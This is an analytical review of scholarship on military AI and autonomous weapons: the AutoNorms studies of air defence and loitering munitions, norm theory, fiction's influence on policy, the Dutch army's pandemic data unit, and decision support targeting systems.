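Two studies from the AutoNorms project looked for such standards in existing weapons. Bode and Watts published the earlier one, *Meaning-less Human Control*, with the campaign group Drone Wars UK in February 2021. It catalogued automated and autonomous functions in 28 air defence systems and examined several disasters. The study concluded that automation had turned operators from active controllers into supervisors who often lacked the time, the understanding of the system and the view of the surroundings they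 needed to question the system's output.

In one case, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. In another, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. That case is less clear, because the ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

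Disasters involving automated air defence are useful as evidence of what armies expected of their operators, which is what matters for a claim about norms. If a crew has a minute to overrule a machine, for example, that limit reflects someone's idea of adequate control. Disasters cannot show how often these systems fail, or whether crews with less automation would do better.

The 2023 study applied the approach to loitering munitions, combining Bode and Watts's catalogue of these weapons, which at least 16 states had acquired, with case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Manufacturers advertise most of the munitions as having a data link for monitoring and a way to abort. But Bode and Watts concluded that sensor-based targeting, in weapons that can search longer and over larger areas, seems to have made it less certain where, when and against whom an army will use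 force. They wrote that control over specific strikes might become "more nominal than meaningful". They were also concerned about attacks on people and in populated areas, and about how widely the weapons' effects can spread.

The findings about where and against whom armies used the munitions are based on visible events. The finding about control is weaker because it depends on the same limited public sources as the catalogue. Bode and Watts ask states to release more technical detail.

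### A norm or only a habit?

Soldiers do many things regularly without thinking that they ought to. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from habits by how people respond to someone who deviates. If most of a town goes to the cinema on Saturdays, nobody blames a neighbour who stays at home, but a man who breaks the custom of removing his hat in church can expect reproach. Similarly, international lawyers treat a practice as customary law only if states follow it because they believe that the law requires or permits it.

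The AutoNorms claim does not clearly meet this test. Bode and Watts write that the use of loitering munitions set precedents for "acceptable" control that nobody has openly acknowledged or scrutinised. It is unclear what distinguishes a standard that nobody acknowledges from a habit.

Bode replies in a 2023 article, "Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity", that the line between the normal and the right is less sharp than Hart's test suggests. People who design, train for and operate a weapon learn what counts as doing the job properly, and this is already a judgement about what one ought to do, even if they never defend it in public. Bode therefore looks for norms both in work with weapons and in what governments say at the UN. Bode infers from air defence that a norm is emerging that gives humans a reduced role in specific decisions to use force.

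This is fairly convincing for air defence, because the standard also exists in writing. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons normally requires senior officials to approve them before development and again before fielding, but exempts supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Officials who write such an exemption regard the practice as acceptable. A military that refused to automate its missile defences and lost a ship as a result would probably face criticism.

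The argument that loitering munitions have made reduced human control the accepted standard is weaker. Manufacturers still say that a person approves each strike, and after the reports from Libya, the maker of the Kargu-2 rewrote its advertising to emphasise the operator's role. It would have had little reason to do so if reduced control were already accepted. Its customers may well use the weapons with less control than it advertises, but they would be breaking a norm that the company still feels it must publicly endorse, so that norm has not yet been replaced.

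### How a film could change a policy

The last of the four debates concerns popular images of AI in war. Autonomous weapons are secret and partly hypothetical, so most people know them from fiction. Officials and journalists can use a familiar film to explain a technical subject quickly, but this can also draw attention to humanoid soldiers and away from software that sorts targets.

The best-documented case of influence is older than this debate. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory*, Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983. In the film, a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether this could really happen. A week later the general replied that the problem was much worse than the president thought, and the inquiry led to a directive on computer security in 1984. Kaplan could trace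 each step because he had a record of the president's question, which historians rarely have.

Scholars of autonomous weapons have mostly studied public opinion instead. Public opinion is also part of the legal debate, where Docherty cites opposition in polls as evidence of the public conscience that the Martens Clause refers to. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned, 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons.

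Horowitz suspected that such answers depended on asking about the weapons without context. In 2016 he published two survey experiments that randomly assigned Americans to read different versions of a scenario. In one, support for developing the weapons rose significantly when respondents read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In the other, respondents were much more willing to support using the weapons if this would protect American troops.

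Because participants were randomly assigned to scenarios, the scenarios must have caused the difference. Horowitz concluded that claims about what the public thinks of such weapons should be modest. That weakens Docherty's use of polls, but it does not show that the public conscience permits the weapons. People also become more willing to accept torture when a scenario includes a ticking bomb, and few lawyers would infer that the public conscience permits torture. Neither experiment measured the influence of fiction.

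In the 2018 paper "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No", Kevin Young and Carpenter asked Americans how familiar they were with films about frightening armed machines and what they thought of autonomous weapons. They reminded some respondents of the films beforehand. People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to the weapons. The reminder had little effect overall, but it strengthened opposition among the keenest viewers.

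Young and Carpenter's result about the reminder deserves more trust than their result about watching the films. They controlled the reminder, so they can show cause and effect, though only for a brief prompt in a questionnaire. They did not control who had watched the films, and people already uneasy about machines may prefer stories in which machines turn on their makers. The films therefore may not have caused the opposition. An experiment on voters also cannot show that any official changed a policy.

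In "Machine Guardians", Watts and Bode compared the stories of the *Terminator* films with official arguments in the American debate on autonomous weapons. The Terminator is a killer in the first film, but in the second, from 1991, a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy. Watts and Bode see a resemblance between this "machine guardian" and the American argument that autonomy in weapons can protect civilians. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, alluded to the films when he called the choice about fully autonomous weapons the "Terminator conundrum".

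Reading texts in this way can show which images were available to officials and which they used, but not that they would have argued differently without the films. The Pentagon had an obvious motive to stress the benefits of its own weapons, and Arkin's case for them did not draw on Hollywood films. A researcher would learn more from drafts, memoirs or interviews that recorded an official changing course after encountering a story, as Reagan did.

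Most of this evidence is American. Bode and Shimona Mohan studied India in "From the Reel to the Real", a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that draws on a survey of Indian respondents. Indian cinema has its own killer robots, as in the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), where a scientist builds a humanoid for the army and a rival reprogrammes it to kill. A survey can establish whether Indians share the fears that researchers found among Americans, and whether those fears are associated with particular films. To connect these fears with India's position in Geneva, researchers would also need evidence from the people who write that position.

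## The gaps, the proposed agenda and the work that followed

According to its abstract, the review raises "a set of open research questions" that could make the field more interdisciplinary. The endnotes show some of what Bode and colleagues considered unsettled. One compares the field with research on remote warfare, which armies conduct from a distance with drones, special forces and local partners. It cites a 2021 article, co-written by Watts, with a title about whether that term was a "buzzword or buzzkill". The same question applies to algorithmic warfare. If remotely piloted drones also make responsibility unclear and lower the threshold for attack, researchers need to find out which problems algorithms add.

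Another endnote leaves open what loitering munitions can do without an operator. Answering that factual question requires engineers, test data or soldiers who have used the weapons, rather than political theory.

The team probably did not have such people in mind when it called for interdisciplinary work. *The Algorithmic Turn in Security and Warfare*, the Center for War Studies' call for papers for the conference that led to the special issue, invited work from seven fields, none of them technical: science and technology studies, political theory, critical geography, history, cultural analysis, international law and IR.

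### The special issue

The conference took place in January 2022. The organisers planned six sessions of four papers each and intended to publish a selection. Their call for papers also covered borders, surveillance and predictive policing, so it was closer to Amoore's original interest in domestic security than the review is. The resulting special issue includes at least one article on each of the review's four debates.

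On strategic stability, Nori Katagiri, a political scientist at Saint Louis University, asks how AI affects the connection between cyberattacks and conventional fighting. Katagiri thinks AI is unlikely to become a major cause of wars that spread from one to the other in the near future, but that it could change the balance of power in peacetime and that its flaws could cause conflicts nobody wants. These flaws include bias against minorities and confounding, in which a hidden third factor makes one thing appear to cause another. Katagiri does not expect governments to use force because a program recommended it, but thinks such flaws will lead to disagreements between them. This is plausible only if officials trust some of the program's output. For example, a government might refuse to bomb a neighbour on a program's recommendation but still accuse that neighbour of a hack because the program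 misread the evidence.

The article on law, *Algorithms and Decision-Making in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is by Denise Garcia, who co-wrote the earlier warning about an AI arms race. Garcia argues that "immoral codes", meaning instructions to target and kill people, reduce humans to data and make unintended violence more likely. In Garcia's view, international humanitarian law developed to regulate hardware and cannot cope with software, so states should prohibit killing outside human oversight. The contrast between hardware and software fits treaties on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, better than it fits the rules of distinction and proportionality, which apply whether a person or software selects the target. But Garcia is right that software is harder to police, because an update can change what a drone attacks without changing anything an inspector could see.

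In "Encoding the Enemy", Jeremy Moses examines the politics of attempts to make algorithmic war ethical. The article's sources include Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who thought politics rested on the distinction between friend and enemy, and Delphi, a program that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained to make moral judgements. Together they suggest a problem with Arkin's proposal for a robot that behaves better than a soldier. Somebody would have to decide who the enemy was before such a robot could follow rules about whom to shoot, and better programming would not make that decision less political.

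Anna-Katharina Ferl's "Imagining Meaningful Human Control" belongs to the debate on imaginaries. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it soon became central to the talks in Geneva, although diplomats could not agree on what "meaningful" meant and mostly dropped the word. Ferl attended meetings in 2021 and 2022 and analysed statements and papers that 34 states and organisations had submitted since 2017. They contained five different pictures of control:

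- Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States expected better technology to solve the problem.
- Russia, Israel and India held that humans are always in charge of weapons, so no new rule is necessary.
- The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the Non-Aligned Movement and a group of ten countries from the Global South treated control as a moral duty.
- Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand stressed that people must make the decisions in war.
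- Germany, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and, to some degree, China saw control as a way to keep the use of weapons lawful.

Ferl argues that these pictures make some policies seem reasonable and others unthinkable. If humans are always in control by definition, as Israel's delegation maintained, there is nothing left to regulate. But the list gives some reason to doubt this argument, because the American and Russian pictures differ and yet both governments opposed a binding treaty. Ferl also found that the countries most likely to build the weapons resisted regulation, while those more likely to face them wanted it. That division was predictable from national interests alone. The narratives probably matter more for the wording of a compromise, since a vague phrase lets governments with opposed interests sign the same text.

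### The Dutch army's data unit

The article that fits the four debates least well has the best evidence. Lauren Gould, Marijn Hoijtink, Martine Jaarsma and Jack Davies studied the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), a unit of the Dutch army. According to IRW, Utrecht University's research programme on remote warfare, a group of military data scientists, programmers and behavioural analysts met at a base in the centre of the country on 20 March 2020, a week after the government announced its first COVID-19 lockdown. Their new commander said "Prepare yourself for experiments" and told them to collect and assess online information and disinformation about the pandemic, using machine learning and predictive modelling to produce analyses for military and civilian decision-makers.

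Nobody had asked the army to do this, and the unit had no legal basis for it. The defence ministry's lawyers warned against the work, but it continued for eight months, until the newspaper *NRC* exposed it and the unit stopped. A request under the Dutch freedom of information law then led to the release of more than 400 military orders, minutes and emails between the unit's commanders, ministry lawyers and senior officers.

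Gould and colleagues read these documents using "assemblage thinking", which treats an organisation as a loose combination of people, software, rules and slogans that somebody has to keep together. It directs attention to moments when the combination might have broken up, such as when the lawyers objected. The researchers found that the unit survived these objections through entrepreneurialism, informality and experimentation. Its members behaved like founders of a start-up, worked around official channels and could present their work as a trial. They drew support from a belief, widely shared in the army, that it had to lead in "information manoeuvre", the use of information to gain an advantage over an opponent.

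Internal emails show how people argued when they did not expect outsiders to read them, which makes them much better evidence than the brochures and press releases behind the catalogue of loitering munitions. But informal arrangements leave fewer records than formal ones, so the documents may understate the practice that Gould and colleagues emphasise.

The researchers also conclude that such practices expand military surveillance and targeting beyond the Netherlands while undermining the rule of law and democratic accountability. A single case, involving a unit that fired no weapons, is not enough evidence for that. It does show that in a democracy with a free press, in-house legal advice failed to stop an unlawful programme and the press stopped it. This is a problem for Anderson and Waxman's plan to rely on states' own legal reviews of new weapons. Those reviews also depend on commanders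 listening to their lawyers, and they cover secret systems that journalists are less likely to discover.

It is less clear how much the algorithms mattered, because soldiers who monitored citizens' posts by hand would have had no legal basis either. Machine learning probably helped the unit by giving it a reason to call its work innovation.

The review does not treat how armies develop and buy software as a separate debate. Its reference list includes earlier work by Hoijtink on the subject, and the AutoNorms team could classify the Dutch case under norms, since its theory covers the design of weapons as well as their use. But a reader who approached the field through the four debates might not think to look inside a defence ministry.

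### Other maps of the field

Later surveys divide the literature differently. Bode's 2024 survey in the *RUSI Journal* separates four established themes from three emerging ones. This makes it easier to see where research is heading than in the 2023 review, which presents its debates side by side. But it also requires judging which new topics will last, and such judgements quickly become outdated in a field that follows current wars.

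A forum that Stéphane Baele edited for *International Studies Review*, also in 2024, covered AI in international politics generally. Its contributors asked how particular technologies affect particular areas of politics, and whether AI deserves to be called a revolution. This approach guards against the vagueness of "algorithmic warfare" as a category. But a question such as who is responsible for a wrongful killing arises with all the technologies, so a collection organised by technology can easily scatter a debate that the AutoNorms map keeps together.

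"Data Science in Military Decision-Making", published in *Global Society* in 2024, was more systematic. It analysed 158 articles and found that social scientists concentrated on the risks of these technologies. Such a count can show an imbalance in the literature that a narrative review without stated selection rules cannot.

In one respect, the finding does not count against the AutoNorms review. A survey of a literature that mostly discusses risks should mostly discuss risks, and the review's reference list includes prominent defenders of military AI, such as Arkin, Anderson and Waxman. An emphasis on risk also does not show that the review is wrong about the risks. Toxicologists write mostly about harm, and nobody takes that as a sign of bias.

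The finding does count against the review's choice of boundaries. None of its four debates is about whether the systems do what their users want, such as finding more real targets, saving soldiers' lives or giving commanders better information. Those questions matter to the ethical and legal debates too, because proportionality compares harm with military advantage. If engineers study the advantage while social scientists study the harm, few people will examine both in the same system, and adding geographers and cultural theorists would not change that.

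### From killer robots to decision support

In their 2026 chapter, Watts and Ølgaard compare popular images of AI with its use in Gaza and Ukraine and find important differences. Daniel Møller Ølgaard works at the Danish armed forces' Institute for Military Technology, so the collaboration crosses one of the boundaries that the 2023 team left in place. In their "revised research agenda", Watts and Ølgaard call for more research on decision support systems and want scholars to be more consciously critical and to consider how popular images of AI may distort the study of it. The 2023 review treated those images as something for scholars to study, but Watts and Ølgaard suggest that the images have influenced scholars themselves. The long concentration on killer robots would be an obvious example.

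A decision support system for targeting typically combines data such as phone records, drone footage and intercepted messages to produce a list or ranking. An officer with a list of names knows who is on it but may not know why each person was included. Control fails differently with loitering munitions, whose users know the target profile but not which object will match it.

The size of the population makes errors more serious. Suppose an army screens a million adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. Its software flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. Despite this apparent accuracy, the list would contain 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so more than half of the people on it would be there by mistake.

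The outcome then depends on how carefully people check the list. At the 20 seconds per target that Israeli officers described in Gaza, staff could get through all 18,900 names in this imaginary example in 105 hours of work. At ten minutes per name, they would need 3,150 hours. An army working at either pace could truthfully say that a human approved every target. A rule that requires a human decision therefore does little unless it also covers how much time and information that person has.

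Gould, Hoijtink and Linde Arentze have studied this process in reverse. Their research, as Utrecht University describes it, starts with harm to civilians in Gaza and traces it back to the officers who used the systems and the companies that built them. They conclude that the promise of faster, more precise war with fewer civilian casualties has not come true. Their approach is well suited to showing who took part in a strike, but less suited to showing that the software increased total harm, because that requires estimating what the same army would have done without the software.

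Others besides Watts and Ølgaard have shifted towards studying decision support systems. Nadibaidze and Bode, of the AutoNorms team, had already published a review of these systems with Qiaochu Zhang in 2024. Garcia has moved in the same direction since the special issue, warning in *AI in military decision-making* (2025) of miscalculation and unintended escalation as AI influences choices that people used to make alone. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from the Global Challenges Foundation, which also published Garcia's essay, reports that several countries already use decision support systems on the battlefield.

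Diplomats have not made the same move. The talks in Geneva concern autonomous weapons and exclude software that only advises a human. Ferl had warned that this focus on selecting and attacking targets helps to legitimise other military uses of AI, including routine work with data. Garcia's call to prohibit killing outside human oversight has the same limitation, since an army that gave its officers 20 seconds per target could claim to comply. Autonomous weapons remain relevant as a subject, since states are still buying them.

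### What counts as an imaginary?

A second revision concerns the fourth debate. In 2026 Rubrick Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts argued that research on imaginaries is weak in its concepts and methods. Ferl's article shows how the conceptual problem arises. Ferl observes that scholars often use "imaginary", "vision", "narrative" and "discourse" interchangeably, and thanks an anonymous reviewer for insisting on a clearer distinction. Ferl then follows Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, in defining sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures".

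By that standard, the Terminator is not an imaginary, because hardly anyone desires the future in the films. The five pictures of human control are not imaginaries either, because none has won general acceptance. Ferl therefore calls them narratives. A looser definition that counted any widely shared picture of a technology would include the Terminator, but it would also make it harder to say what is not an imaginary.

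It is difficult to show that ideas about AI changed anything. The contributors Csernatoni and colleagues brought together see myths and narratives as driving AI's growing role in war, and describe AI-driven militarism as a self-fulfilling prophecy. This causal claim can be tested. If they are right, governments should buy more military AI after officials come to believe that it is inevitable, and not only after rivals acquire it or prices fall. A researcher would have to establish the order of events in particular purchases, much as Gould and colleagues did with the Dutch emails.

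### From studying practices to proposing them

The AutoPractices project, which Bode led with EU funding from June 2024 to December 2025, built on the idea that if everyday practices create norms without public debate, someone who dislikes the norms could try to change the practices. The project, whose full title includes the phrase "from the bottom up", aimed to identify practices that sustain and strengthen human control. All five people who wrote the 2023 review took part, along with Alexander Blanchard and Shimona Mohan. The Center for War Studies (2026) published a report from the project on 12 January 2026. HuMach, another project led by Bode, studies how humans and machines share agency in military decisions, so it is relevant to decision support as well as to weapons.

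It is hard to tell how much the 2023 article contributed to any of this. Ferl cites it, but only for the growth of academic interest in autonomous weapons. Many of the same people worked on the later projects and revisions, and they might have done that work without writing the review first.

AutoPractices also changed the position of the team, which had criticised armies for making norms out of public view. A working method that experts propose and officers adopt would avoid public debate too, even if it gave operators more control. The best answer is probably to publish the proposed practices and let governments debate them, but the practices would then be less of an alternative to diplomacy than "from the bottom up" suggests.

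In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, an article about the AutoNorms results, Bode says that developers need to settle questions about human control while they design and test a system, because there are limits to what anyone can change once it is in use. According to the same article, American officials first argued that existing law was enough, then became more open to voluntary principles under Joe Biden. More recently, Bode says, they have returned to deregulation and put pressure on companies that try to limit how armies use their technology. Working from the bottom up may be the only option when a government does not want binding rules, but it becomes much harder when that government also objects to the limits that developers set for themselves.
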